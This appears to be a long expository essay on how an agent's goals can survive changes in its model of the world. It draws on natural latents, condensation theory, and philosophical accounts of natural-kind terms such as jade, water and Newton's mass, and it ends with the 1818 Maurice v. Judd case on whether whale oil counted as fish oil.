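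The scientists guess that something travels from A to B, and they train a model that reproduces the pattern. That model must contain the reason for the extra coincidences. A new coincidence counts as a glider if the same reason explains it. The researchers think the approach would apply equally to a strawberry in a model of quantum field theory, so it should also apply to a diamond.

They aren't sure the method works. In their model, gliders form by chance at the start, which partly explains the coincidences. If a larger pattern of cells later began to emit gliders, the method might flag those gliders as anomalies. That would be a serious limitation for a diamond maximiser, which would make almost all its diamonds in ways that never occurred in its training.

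Even a correct translation may leave open how far a concept extends. The discussion of *Implications of automated ontology identification* includes a plan for surgery that would turn a dog into its own mirror image. The dog's organs would be healthy, but it would starve because, with its molecules reversed, it could not digest any food on Earth. Reversing a diamond would change nothing that people care about. A system would have to know what people value about dogs to see that only the dog's reversal matters, and examples of ordinary healthy dogs may not show what people value.

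A commenter replies that a system can leave ambiguous cases undecided and choose plans whose results are clear. A diamond maximiser could do that by making diamonds only from carbon-12. The policy works less well for chimpanzees, because they already exist and the system has to treat them in some way even if it leaves their status undecided.

### How people keep using old categories

In *Ontological crisis in humans* (2012), the cryptographer Wei Dai suggests how human values have survived several revolutions in physics. He imagines a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its goal refers to everyday objects and their shapes and colours. A prankster replaces its world-model with one based on particle physics, and the robot crashes because its utility function takes a list of objects as input and the new model supplies something else.

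Dai argues that people avoid the crash by never making the replacement. Their everyday models still contain themselves, other people and inert matter, and pain in these models is a property of a person. People have only added some rules of thumb for using physics in limited circumstances, such as when a doctor calculates a dose of radiation, so they can use modern physics without deciding which movements of particles amount to pain.

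On this view, losing one's religion, which Pärnpuu uses to introduce ontological crises, is a mild case at most. A world of gods, people and matter is much more like a world of people and matter than like a world of particles. A commenter points out that the change may still be large for someone who ranked avoiding God's displeasure above everything else, since considerations that had hardly affected their choices would now decide them.

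A machine could copy the human arrangement by keeping an everyday model for its goals and a detailed model for its predictions, but it would need a link between the two. Another commenter suggests that people already have one. A person forms an everyday model of the world through perception and then makes a value judgement based on that model, so the two steps together assign a value to any state of the world. But perception makes mistakes. A convincing fake in the vault produces an everyday model with a diamond in it and is valued as a real diamond, the same error the human simulator makes.

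Dai doubts that the arrangement can last. It works while each person has one body and one mind, but it doesn't determine how many votes to give someone with a thousand copies running on different computers, or how to count the pain of several merged minds. He is also less confident than Yudkowsky that human values can be rescued. Evolution assembled people's world-models piecemeal, and there may be no principled way to translate them into physics.

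## Temperature, and when a concept must survive a change of theory

When scientists stopped believing in caloric, the supposed fluid of heat, they kept the concept of temperature. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a theorem about when a concept must survive such a change. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions but may explain them in completely different ways. The theorem gives the conditions under which Alice can be sure that Bob's model contains her concept in some form, even if she knows nothing else about his model.

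Alice's concept is a latent variable, or "latent" for short. A latent is a quantity that an agent uses to explain its observations but does not observe directly. For example, people use temperature to explain the height of the mercury in a thermometer.

### Two regions of a gas

Consider two small regions, far apart, in a sealed box of gas at a uniform temperature. Let X₁ be the positions and velocities of the molecules in the left region, X₂ those in the right region, and Λ the temperature.

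Someone who doesn't know the temperature can use one region to predict the other, because fast molecules on the left suggest fast molecules on the right. Someone who already knows the temperature learns nothing more about the right region by looking at the left. Wentworth and Lorell call this property mediation:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Temperature also has a property they call redundancy, which means that either region alone reveals it. Even a small region contains so many molecules that their average energy gives a very good estimate. There are therefore two functions, f₁ and f₂, such that

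Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A natural latent is a variable with both properties.

Wentworth (2025), in *The Plan*, explains why a gas has such a variable. Every collision between molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their velocities, so detailed knowledge of the gas soon becomes useless for prediction. Only the total energy (or, equivalently here, the temperature), the number of molecules and the volume remain useful. This follows from the physics of the gas, so Wentworth expects the same quantities to be useful to a human, an alien or a superintelligence.

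In practice, both properties hold only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the error in redundancy by entropy, the average amount of information a person still lacks. For a fair coin toss, this is one bit until the person learns the result, then zero. Nobody could work out a temperature to endless decimal places from one region, so Alice has to round hers. Coarser rounding makes the temperature easier to recover from one region but leaves some of the connection between the regions unexplained.

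### What Alice can guarantee

The first step in the proof is to show that any mediating variable must determine any redundant variable. Suppose Bob has a variable that mediates between the two regions. Given its value, the regions are independent, so a temperature calculated from the left region is independent of one calculated from the right. But the two temperatures are always equal, and two independent quantities are certain to be equal only if each has a single possible value. Each value of Bob's variable therefore allows only one temperature, so his variable determines Alice's.

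Bob's variable might be the average energy of a molecule or a list of a billion velocities. Either way, some function converts it into Alice's temperature. If Alice's goal was to keep the gas at 20 degrees, that function lets us express the goal in Bob's model. It serves the same purpose as de Blanc's map φ, but the observations that Alice and Bob share determine it, so we don't need to search for a map that fits.

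Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob may use the complete state of the left region as his variable. It mediates trivially, since someone who knows everything about the left region can learn nothing more about it from the right. If Alice's concept must be a function of whatever Bob uses, it must be a function of the left region alone. By the same argument, it must be a function of the right region alone, so it is redundant.

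The guarantee covers only the information in the natural latent. A believer in caloric could use a temperature and a fluid to explain the link between the regions. A replacement theory has to keep the temperature but can drop everything else, including the fluid. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents for the same two regions, each latent determines the other, so their concepts differ only in how they label the same possibilities.

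### A biased coin

To show how the theorem handles errors, Wentworth and Lorell use a coin whose unknown bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is the side that came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, because the flips are independent once she knows it. The median is nearly redundant, because both batches usually have the same majority.

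The exceptions are coins that are close to fair. A batch of 1,000 flips locates the bias to within about 0.03, so the second batch leaves real doubt about the first batch's majority only when the bias is between roughly 0.47 and 0.53. The bias falls in that range about 6 percent of the time, and the doubt is then close to one bit, so the average doubt is roughly 0.06 bits. The exact figure is 0.058.

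The uncertainty about the redundant variable, given the mediating variable, is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. Here that bound is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. The actual uncertainty about the first batch's majority, given the bias, is only about 0.04 bits.

### Two halves of a genome

Wentworth and Lorell do not discuss species, so what follows is only an illustration. Suppose a sample of frogs contains two equally common species. Let X₁ be one half of a frog's genome, X₂ the other half and Λ the species label, and suppose the two halves are independent once one knows the label. If a biologist with only half a genome would name the wrong species with probability e, the redundancy error is

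h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

The label itself carries one bit, so a bound of one bit or more guarantees nothing.

| Error from half a genome | Redundancy error | Bound on what Bob's variable leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 0.16 bits |
| 5% | 0.29 bits | 0.57 bits |
| 11% | 0.50 bits | 1.00 bits |
| 20% | 0.72 bits | 1.44 bits |

At 1 percent, any model that explains why the two halves go together must contain almost all the information in the species label. At 20 percent, as might happen with heavy hybridisation, this is no longer guaranteed, and Bob could lose most of the label. If he used one half of the genome as his variable, he would lack 0.72 of the label's one bit. Actual hybrids would make things worse, because both halves of a hybrid's genome reflect how mixed its ancestry is. The two species labels would then no longer explain all of the correlation between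 the halves, and a model with a sliding scale of ancestry might explain the data better.

Redundancy and mediation protect a category in different ways when biologists divide a species. Suppose that either half of a frog's genome shows whether it belongs to the old species, which included 10,000 lowland frogs and 300 mountain frogs, and also which of the two populations it comes from. The old label is then redundant, so any later model that explains the link between the halves must still determine it. But the old label doesn't mediate, because within the old species the halves still share the information about which population the frog comes from, an average of 0.19 bits. An agent with only the old label therefore can't express the new distinction. A failure of mediation is a sign that a category may later split, and an agent could check for it before attaching a goal to the category. Wentworth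 and Lorell similarly suggest that scientists could test whether their concepts are likely to survive in theories nobody has thought of yet.

### What the theorem assumes and leaves out

Alice and Bob must agree on how to divide what they observe into two parts and on the probability of every observation. Both must also have variables that fully explain the link between the parts. In *Condensation and relevance*, the AI researcher Abram Demski (2026) gives scientific instrument readings as an example of something two agents might agree on from the start.

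Agents usually adopt a new theory because it predicts something better, so an ontological crisis often begins with a disagreement about predictions. The theorem can still apply, because Alice and Bob need to agree only on their predictions about the two parts. Chemists before and after the discovery of the neutron would agree about most of carbon's chemical behaviour, so a concept of carbon that is natural over that behaviour survives the change of theory. They would disagree about radioactive decay, and the theorem doesn't help decide whether carbon-14 should count as carbon.

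The theorem also doesn't address whether anyone values the concept that survives. Suppose two protected species of frog turn out to be the males and females of one species. If the sexes differ in both colour and call, the old distinction is still redundant, and any good model of colours and calls will contain it. An agent could easily translate the distinction and go on protecting the two groups separately. Whether it should depends on why people protected them, which it can't learn from their colours and calls.

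### The pointers problem

Wentworth's earlier essay *The Pointers Problem* explains why he wanted such a theorem. People's values depend mostly on latent variables. People cared about trees and each other before anyone had heard of quantum fields, so their values don't require a complete physical description of the world. But their values aren't about sense data either, as Hibbard's concern for his dogs shows.

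The pointers problem is to find which variables in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and to define what "correspond" means. Without an answer, it is unclear what an AI that learned someone's values would be learning. Wentworth compares such an AI to a program that is supposed to imitate a text-search tool but has no access to text.

Some concepts, such as perpetual motion machines, may correspond to nothing in the world. Wentworth is more hopeful about trees, because examining one tree tells an observer something about other trees, and even an alien with a very different model of the world could notice that pattern. Natural latents provide a condition one can check to see whether different models can share a concept in this way.

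However, many things people value don't meet the condition. In the example of the painting and its perfect copy, no observation reveals which crate holds the original, so that fact isn't redundant over the observations. An agent could switch to a model that predicts every sensor reading equally well but no longer represents which crate holds the original.

### Do minds converge on the same concepts?

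The natural abstraction hypothesis is a much broader claim than the theorem. It holds that a wide variety of minds in the same environment will come to use approximately the same concepts. The theorem shows that natural latents translate, but not that the important concepts are natural latents or that minds will use them. In Daniel Filan's 2022 interview, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth keeps the structure of the world separate from the internal structure of minds, because the claim that one comes to reflect the other is a real claim only if the two are distinct.

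Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to expect this. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains the link between two parts of the world, so a system that can pass along only a little information should tend to pass along the latent. It is also the largest variable that either part alone reveals, so a system that can't rely on any single input should tend to track it. They also point out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples. That is too few to single out one meaning among all possible ones, so babies must already have a short list of likely meanings.

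The argument about babies is convincing about humans. But babies have similar brains, so a short list that comes from the human brain would explain their success as well as one that comes from the world. Researchers have also found similar features in different neural networks, though they mostly learned from the same kinds of human text and photographs.

A commenter on *The Plan* objects that concepts such as love, humour and perhaps consciousness may be natural for humans but not for an AI, because they depend on how human minds work. How people's values change as they learn and reflect may depend on this too. If so, the concepts that matter most for an AI's goals could be the ones least likely to carry over. Chairs may be a mild example, since stools, rocking chairs and aeroplane seats have little in common except that a human body can sit on them.

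*The Plan* contains a partial reply. Wentworth's approach is to understand abstraction well enough to read an AI's internal concepts, look among them for a good target, and redirect the AI's search for plans towards it. The target therefore doesn't have to be "love", or human values as a whole. The gas example shows that some concepts depend very little on the mind that uses them, but it doesn't show that love is one of them.

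Arguably, an AI would also learn such concepts in order to predict people, even if it had no use for them itself. Someone's letters and her behaviour in an emergency may both reveal whom she loves. That makes love fairly redundant, but it would hardly mediate between them, because they also share information about her temperament, health and wealth. The theorem would then protect a rough version of the concept at best, and the details people care about might be lost.

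Even if a concept carries over perfectly, an AI may not value it. Another commenter on the same post distinguishes between an AI having a concept and people being able to point the AI at it. Wentworth seems to accept that convergence isn't enough. In the 2023 version of his plan, he expected the part about natural abstractions to hold, but he gave simply rewarding neural networks in the obvious ways a roughly 10 percent chance of working.

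A third commenter suggests that people find some high-level physical descriptions natural only because they can't follow many interacting causes at once. No simple diagram explains why methanol freezes at −98°C rather than −96°C, although a computer simulation of its molecules gives the answer. An AI that can keep track of far more causes might have less use for human simplifications. This objection is weaker for temperature, because chaotic collisions limit what any observer can predict, but many other useful concepts don't depend on a physical limit like this.

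Light has a temperature but contains no molecules, so temperature can't always be the average energy of molecules. Wentworth and Lorell's conditions suggest a test for whether two concepts are really one. Gas and light in a box at equilibrium pass, because measuring either one gives the same temperature, and knowing that temperature explains the link between them. The heat of a fire and the heat of a chili pepper fail, because measuring one reveals nothing about the other, so the test supports treating them as separate concepts.

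### Condensation

Robert Adragna raises the problem that a dataset may contain too many natural latents. The concept "dog" captures what all the dogs in a collection share, but every smaller group of dogs also shares something more, such as having three legs and grey fur. Thirty dogs form more than a billion groups. If each group has its own natural latent, the theorem gives no reason to expect two minds to choose the same ones.

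Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, deals with whole systems of concepts. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains it with the example of an information desk. Visitors may ask several questions at once, and each notebook behind the desk has tags for the questions it helps to answer. The clerk must fetch every notebook with a matching tag, and the goal is to keep the total amount of text fetched small. Fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, so it helps to put the equations in a separate notebook tagged for both subjects. Otherwise, the clerk must fetch the same material twice for a visitor who asks about both.

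Kirchner (2026) gives a small example in *Elementary condensation*. A fair coin decides whether three words will be about animals or tools. Each word is then one of two equally likely words on that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". If each notebook describes one complete word, it needs two bits, so answering a question about the first two words requires reading four bits. But those words contain only three bits of information, because they share a topic. A better system has a one-bit notebook for the topic, tagged for all three words, and a one-bit notebook for each word. The same question then requires reading three bits, the lowest possible number. If the topic notebook is tagged for only the second and third words, the first word's notebook has to repeat the topic, and the total returns to four bits.

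Eisenstat proves a form of agreement between any two systems that use the least possible information to answer every question. For any set of questions, the notebooks in one system whose tags include the whole set together determine the corresponding notebooks in the other. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) shows that the agreement between natural latents is a special case, with one notebook tagged for everything and one for each observation.

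This partly answers Adragna. If each dog's colour is independent of the others', a group of dogs that all happen to be grey shares no information about colour that would save the clerk any text, so it gets no notebook. A group of related dogs would get one, because one dog's colour helps predict another's.

Gillen and Chiang's main example resembles a classification of animals into genera and species, although they don't make the comparison. It has 36 points in four clusters, and the clusters form two groups. A model with separate variables for the groups, the clusters and the individual points scores well on most sets of points, while a model that predicts each point from all the earlier ones scores badly on most sets. The first model still isn't perfect. That would require any single observation to reveal every shared variable that affects it, and one point locates the centre of its cluster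 fairly well but not exactly.

Perfect condensation is therefore rare, and Demski notes that for some data even a good approximation is impossible. He adds that the theory counts the text a clerk fetches but ignores the work of using it, which could matter a great deal to a real mind. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting*, by Gillen, describes a flaw in the version that uses binary strings. A random string of 1,000 digits in which 70 percent are ones contains about 880 bits of information. But if each digit has its own notebook, each notebook takes at least one bit, or 1,000 in total, so recording the 70 percent figure saves nothing. Letting the shared notebook assign probabilities to the contents of the others, and counting fewer bits for likely contents, might fix this.

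Kirchner has computed costs for features taken from small language models, and the costs distinguish good features from random ones in several tests. He has not tested whether two low-cost systems agree, which he considers the biggest gap in his work. Machine-learning researchers have related results based on different assumptions. In *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, Zheng and colleagues (2025) prove that a learner can identify hidden concepts if its data cover sufficiently diverse classes, and that it can still identify some of them when the data don't fully meet this condition.

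Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, tries to extend the agreement to imperfect systems. The agreement becomes nearly one-to-one when concepts are well separated in scale. A tree and its branches may not be, since someone who never looks at the branches will have a poor idea of the tree's shape. In Eisenstat's example, two agents summarise a random walk, a path made of random steps up or down, by its position at different sets of moments. No single variable of one agent matches a variable of the other, but each is roughly a function of a few of the other's. A value attached to one old concept would then depend on several new ones. The agent could estimate the old concept from these, but would still have to decide how to act where the estimate is uncertain.

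## Jade and water: whether nature or people decide where a word applies

An agent that finds its old concept spread over several new ones seems to have to choose what to value. In the early 1970s, the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed a view of language on which there is no such choice for words like "water", "gold" and "tiger". Speakers attach the word to some samples, and it then covers everything with the same underlying nature, including things nobody has seen yet. Later speakers inherit the word through a chain of use that leads back to the samples, and none of them needs to know what that nature is. When scientists discover it, they also discover where the word applied all along.

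### Water and Twin Earth

On the older view, a word applies to whatever fits the description speakers associate with it. For "tiger", that might be a four-legged, meat-eating, cat-like animal with a tawny coat and black stripes. Koslicki (2008), in *Natural Kinds and Natural Kind Terms*, reviews the arguments against this view. A robot could fit the description without being a tiger. Speakers could also be wrong about tigers. If they saw stripes only because of a mass hallucination, for example, real tigers would not fit the description.

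In his best-known argument, Putnam imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers has a different chemical composition, which he calls XYZ. The liquid looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst. In 1750, no chemist on either planet could have told the two liquids apart, and people on both planets would have described what they called "water" the same way. Putnam holds that people on Earth were nevertheless talking about H₂O and their twins about XYZ, because what each group's word referred to depended on its own samples. A visitor from Earth who called XYZ "water" would have been mistaken, although nobody could have shown it at the time.

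Suppose a town in 1750 could have built a machine to keep its wells full of water. Chemists then believed that water was an element, so the machine's model would have treated it as one. If "water" meant "the clear, drinkable element", the goal would no longer have applied to anything a few decades later, when chemists learned that water is a compound. If Kripke and Putnam are right, the goal was about H₂O, the stuff in the wells, from the start, and the machine would only have to identify that stuff in its new theory. On their view, a value therefore seems able to survive any change of theory. Hacking (2007) explains in *Putnam's Theory of Natural Kinds and Their Names Is Not the Same as Kripke's* that Putnam wanted something similar for science. Putnam argued that people who learn radically new things about acids are still talking about acids. He was responding to Paul Feyerabend, who thought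 that new theories change the meanings of old words.

Koslicki points out that the arguments show only that descriptions don't determine what a word covers. For a goal to survive in this way, the samples must also share one underlying nature, and it must be clear what counts as "the same" nature.

Putnam thought that sameness depends on people's interests. He wrote that something is the same liquid as the water around here if it is a liquid that shares that water's important physical properties. Normally the important properties are what a thing is made of and how its parts fit together. But he said that whether a piece of iron made of a single isotope is the same substance as ordinary iron, which is a mixture of isotopes, may depend on our interests. Hacking suggests that the words "essence" for Kripke and "interest" for Putnam could mark the difference between the two philosophers.

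Hacking's own example is aqua regia, a mixture of nitric and hydrochloric acid that alchemists prized because it dissolves gold, which neither acid does alone. It is not a compound, and its exact proportions don't matter. Someone who thought a natural kind must have a single chemical structure would say aqua regia isn't one. But alchemists counted any mixture of the two acids that dissolved gold as the same liquid.

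The same question applies to water. In heavy water, the hydrogen atoms have an extra neutron. People call it water, and a little of it occurs in every well, but a mammal that drinks nothing else eventually dies. Chemists can describe the difference exactly, but to decide whether it may fill the wells with heavy water, the town's machine must also take into account that the town wants the water for drinking. Putnam later rejected the claim that water is necessarily H₂O. He noted that real water also contains larger molecules such as H₄O₂, and asked whether a bowl of those would be a bowl of water.

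Kripke and Putnam disagreed about what would follow if the creatures people call cats turned out to be robots. Putnam thought this would show that cats are robots. Kripke thought it would show that those creatures are not cats, because cats are necessarily animals. If a machine had the job of looking after the town's cats, that job would still cover these creatures if Putnam is right, but would never have covered them if Kripke is right.

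### One fossil, many kinds

Another difficulty is that any sample belongs to many kinds at once. The philosopher Joseph LaPorte (2004), in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, discusses the fossil that gave *Tyrannosaurus rex* its name. It came from a *T. rex*, but also from a dinosaur, an animal and a big thing. Pointing at the fossil doesn't settle which of these the new name covers. Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as", because the speaker has to point at the fossil as a member of one kind and not another.

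LaPorte doesn't think the problem is fatal. Henry Fairfield Osborn, who published the name in 1905, said he was naming the species to which the fossil belonged. Neither dinosaurs as a whole nor big things are a species, so a little description rules out most of the unwanted kinds, and the sample rules out the rest.

The same remedy helps with an instruction to "protect frogs like this one", which could cover all amphibians or only the frogs in one pond. Adding the word "species" excludes both readings, but others remain because biologists have more than one criterion for what a species is. The word also gives an odd result when biologists divide a species. They tie each species name to a type specimen, a single preserved organism usually kept in a public collection, and after a division the old name stays with whichever group includes that specimen.

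In the example of the 10,000 lowland frogs and the 300 mountain frogs, the lowland frogs keep the old name, so the type specimen must have come from the marshes. If the original collector had walked up to the lakes instead, the mountain frogs would have kept the name. A machine that followed the name would then protect a different group of animals because of where someone once collected a specimen. The specimen need not be typical of its species. LaPorte mentions that it may be an unusual individual or a fragment of a skeleton.

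### Two minerals with one name

Jade is the standard example of a word whose samples turned out not to share one nature. Liu, Hughes and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Bangle*, trace the discovery to the French chemist Alexis Damour. In 1846, Damour published an analysis of a piece of white jade and placed it among the amphiboles, a family of minerals. In 1863, he examined bright green jade that had reached Paris after French and British troops looted the Summer Palace near Beijing. It was a different mineral, which he named jadeite. The white piece was nephrite. Both minerals are tough enough for fine carving and take a good polish, but nephrite is mainly a silicate of calcium and magnesium, while jadeite is a silicate of sodium and aluminium.

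LaPorte treats jade as a real case of Twin Earth, according to Metapsychology's review of his book, *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*. The Chinese had carved nephrite for thousands of years when they met a similar stone with a different microstructure, much as the visitor to Twin Earth meets XYZ. If Putnam were right, they should have refused to call it jade, but after a period of debate they did call it jade. LaPorte thinks they could have accepted or refused the name without making a mistake, because the earlier use of the word hadn't settled the question. Either answer would have made the word more precise.

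This makes the answer a stipulation, meaning a decision, not forced by the facts, about where a word applies. LaPorte accepts that speakers use samples to fix what their words refer to. But he argues that investigation often turns up several kinds that the samples might represent, and that scientists then choose one, using information that the person who coined the word could not have had. He applies the argument widely, even to the statement that whales are mammals and not fish.

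Jade suggests that things can share a name without sharing a microstructure. LaPorte uses "topaz" and "ruby" to show that a shared microstructure isn't enough for a shared name. People first used "topaz" only for a yellow stone, then extended it to blue stones that were basically the same mineral. Rubies and sapphires are also the same mineral, corundum, but nobody extended "ruby" to blue corundum. A machine that took "ruby" to mean any stone with the same mineral structure as the samples would wrongly count sapphires as rubies.

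### Did anyone decide?

The word's history is messier than this account. The American Museum of Natural History's *"Jade" By Any Other Name* traces it to the sixteenth century, when Spanish conquerors found people in Mesoamerica wearing a stone as an amulet. The Spanish called it *piedra de la yjada*, "stone of the loin", which became *lapis nephriticus* in Latin. By the middle of the next century, Europeans had forgotten the stone but still used its name, which they applied to carvings arriving from China. The American stone was jadeite, and the traditional Chinese one was nephrite. Both "jade" and "nephrite" therefore began as names for what mineralogists now call jadeite.

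If the first samples had permanently fixed what "jade" refers to, the word would cover only jadeite, and most of China's ancient jade carvings would not be jade. Hacking tells this history in a separate 2007 article, *The Contingencies of Ambiguity*, which expands on LaPorte's discussion. He calls the full story almost bizarre and concludes that naming depends on accident far more than most theorists of reference admit. He adds that Kripke had already allowed for such cases by observing that a name can shift from one real thing to another.

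The Chinese part of LaPorte's example is also doubtful. Hughes, Leelawatanasuk and colleagues (2012), drawing on Hacking's article, report in *Chinese Jade • Guangzhou Jade Market Puzzle* that the Chinese understood that the Burmese stone was different, whereas Putnam had written that they do not recognise a difference between the two minerals. They called its vivid green variety *feicui*, after the kingfisher. Some of the stone had reached China centuries before merchants began importing it commercially, which Gina Barnes dates to after 1784. Liu and colleagues add that Chinese has no exact equivalent of "jade". The nearest word, *yù*, covers both jades as well as agate, turquoise, lapis lazuli and many other carving stones. Since Chinese speakers apparently had this broad word and gave the new stone its own name, they may never have had to decide whether a word for one mineral should cover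 another.

This weakens LaPorte's example more than his argument, because Europeans did face the question after 1863, once they knew that "jade" covered two minerals. They could have kept the word for nephrite, which most of the old carvings were made of, or for jadeite, which had the name first. They went on using it for both, and no later discovery about either mineral could show that they were wrong. But dealers may have carried on as before without anyone making a decision.

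Some later choices were deliberate. Liu and colleagues want gemologists to replace "jadeite" with "fei cui", partly because jadeite is the name of a mineral and the gem is a rock. They are trying to change how people use a word and don't claim to have discovered anything new about the stone.

### Newton's mass

The philosopher Hartry Field showed in *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference* (1973) that many old statements are plainly true or false even if they contain a word whose samples leave open which of two things it refers to. His example is Isaac Newton's word "mass".

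Relativity theory has two quantities that could be what Newton meant. A body's rest mass, m₀, doesn't depend on how fast the body is moving. Its relativistic mass does:

m = m₀ / √(1 − v²/c²)

Here v is the body's speed and c is the speed of light. A body with a rest mass of 1 kilogram has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms at 60 percent of the speed of light. At the speed of an airliner, the two masses differ by less than one part in a trillion, so nothing in Newton's experience could have led him to distinguish them.

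Newton's followers held that a body's mass is the same for every observer, which is true only of rest mass. They also held that momentum equals mass times velocity, which is true only of relativistic mass. Field argues that no fact about how Newton used the word "mass" makes it refer to one quantity rather than the other, so it "partially denoted" both. On his account, one tests a sentence by substituting each quantity in turn, using the same one throughout the sentence. The sentence is true if both substitutions make it true, false if both make it false, and otherwise neither.

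| Old sentence | With rest mass | With relativistic mass |
|---|---|---|
| Of two bodies moving at the same speed, the one with more mass has more momentum. | True | True |
| A body's mass is the same for every observer. | True | False |
| Momentum equals mass times velocity. | False | True |
| A body's mass is the same for every observer, and momentum equals mass times velocity. | False | False |

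The last sentence is false, although each half is true of one of the quantities. Someone who let the meaning of "mass" change halfway through would wrongly accept it.

### Which instructions need a decision

Field wrote his rule for statements, but it can be adapted to instructions. An agent can list the possible readings of a word and look for an action that complies with the instruction on all of them. If it finds one, it can still follow the instruction despite the split. If every available action breaks the instruction on at least one reading, someone has to decide what the word should cover.

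Suppose a museum owns carvings in nephrite and jadeite, and its founder left instructions about "jade" before anyone knew that these were two different minerals. The word might cover either mineral or both.

| Instruction | Action that complies on every reading | Is a decision needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Wear gloves when handling jade. | Wear gloves for both minerals. | No |
| Lend no jade abroad. | Lend neither mineral. | No |
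| Buy a jade cup. | Buy one of each. | Only if there is money for just one |
| Fill the new case with jade and nothing else. | None | Yes |
| Sell every carving that is not jade. | None | Yes |

An agent can usually still follow a prohibition by obeying it on its broadest reading. But a museum that lends neither mineral could be refusing loans its founder would have welcomed. An agent should also keep to one reading across related instructions, as Field requires within a sentence. If a machine has to insure all the jade and sell everything else, it shouldn't exclude jadeite from "jade" when deciding what to insure and then include it when deciding what to sell, because the jadeite would be neither insured nor sold.

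The same approach works for goals that come in degrees. In the frog example, plan A was better on one reading of the goal and plan B on the other. Suppose the system found a third plan that gave the lowland frogs a 99 percent chance of survival and the mountain frogs 80 percent. The chance that some frogs survive would be 99.8 percent, compared with 99.1 under plan A. The chance that both groups survive would be about 79 percent, compared with 72 under plan B. The third plan is better on both readings, so the system could adopt it without settling what "the species" means.

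However, the test works only if the list includes the right reading. The museum's founder may have cared about Chinese craftsmanship and not about minerals. If so, a fine agate carving might belong in the new case more than a crude nephrite one, but this would not follow from any of the three readings.

Where an instruction passes the test, it may be best to leave the word vague. *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, a critical review of LaPorte's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, expresses doubt that vague words constantly tend to become precise, or that it would be good if they did. The reviewer sees no benefit in persuading people that snakes are lizards or birds are dinosaurs, because people seldom distinguish animals to keep up with the latest account of their evolution.

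### A machine that defers to science

These theories are about human language, so applying them to a machine's goals is an extrapolation. Suppose designers tell a machine to value members of some natural kind and to accept whatever scientists conclude about what belongs to that kind.

If Kripke is right, this is a good instruction, provided the samples share one nature. Scientists who revise what belongs to the kind are then correcting a mistake, and freezing the old category would preserve it. The machine is like a collector who learns that some of the "gold" in her safe is pyrite, a mineral that looks like gold. She still values gold, and she now knows better which of her things are gold. Putnam's view supports deference less strongly, because it makes sameness depend on interests, and a mineralogist's interests may differ from those of the machine's owners.

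If LaPorte is right, some revisions correct mistakes and others stipulate how a word will be used, and the machine should treat them differently. It should accept the finding that jade is two minerals. It doesn't have the same reason to accept a mineralogist's proposal to keep the word for only one of them, because the mineralogist wants a convenient classification and may know nothing about why the machine's owners value jade. The machine should ask its owners to make that choice.

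One way to tell whether a revision reflects a finding or a choice is to ask whether a person who rejected it would make false predictions. Someone who thinks pyrite is the same metal as gold will wrongly expect it to be as dense as gold. Two people who know all about jadeite and nephrite but disagree over whether jadeite is "jade" will make the same predictions about every stone. Real revisions often combine a finding with a choice, so a machine would have to separate them before applying the test.

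The strongest reply to LaPorte is that jade is an unusual case. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) treats it as something that many people might wrongly suppose to be a natural kind. On this view, jade shows what happens when a word's samples are mixed. It doesn't show that chemists merely stipulated that water is H₂O, since samples of water overwhelmingly share one composition. Koslicki defends Kripke and Putnam in a similar way against objections about impurities and isotopes. Speakers intend their words to match the real divisions among things, but they often fail to find those divisions at first and have to revise their words later. Such a revision can carry out their original intention, which makes it more than a free choice.

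This reply is convincing for ordinary samples. Anyone in 1750 who pointed at a well and said "water" was talking about something that is almost entirely H₂O, and the discovery of heavy water did not change that. The reply is weaker when several real divisions are available to match. The difference between hydrogen and oxygen is real, and so is the difference between ordinary and heavy hydrogen. An intention to follow real divisions doesn't determine which of these should limit the word "water".

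People can usually ignore such cases because they are rare. A machine that makes things in large quantities may not be able to, because the doubtful cases might be the easiest to produce. The diamond maximiser, for example, could build most of its diamonds from carbon-14.

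## Whales, dolphins and fish: categories that serve different purposes

In December 1818, a New York jury had to decide whether whale oil was "fish oil" under the state's inspection law. Most naturalists agreed by then that whales are mammals, so a machine that deferred to them would have exempted whale oil from the law. The jury decided that the law covered whale oil, which may have served the law's purpose better.

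### Maurice v. Judd

The legislature wanted to protect the public from contaminated oil. Inspectors had to gauge, inspect and brand all fish oil sold in New York, and could collect a $25 penalty for every uninspected barrel, according to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Maurice v. Judd, 1818*. On 1 July 1818, the merchant Samuel Judd bought three casks of uninspected whale oil, according to Time to Eat the Dogs' *Book Review* (2008) of D. Graham Burnett's history of the case. James Maurice, an inspector, sued him for the penalty, and Judd replied that whales are not fish.

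Judd's star witness was Samuel Mitchill, a former US senator and a professor of natural history at Columbia. He testified that a whale was "no more a fish than a man" and that only politicians and lawyers still pretended otherwise. According to Lateral Magazine's *When Whales Were Fish*, he also testified that artisans and manufacturers distinguished whale oil from fish oil by its character.

The leather dealer Losee Van Ostrand, however, told the court that "fish oil" meant every kind of marine oil. His trade used oil to work hides, and when it could get no liver oil, it used the other kinds, with whale oil mixed in. Another witness had known of frauds in whale oil and thought inspection would end them. Maurice's lawyers conceded the zoology but argued that courts should read a statute according to common usage, and they cited scripture as evidence of that usage. The jury took 15 minutes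 to find for Maurice.

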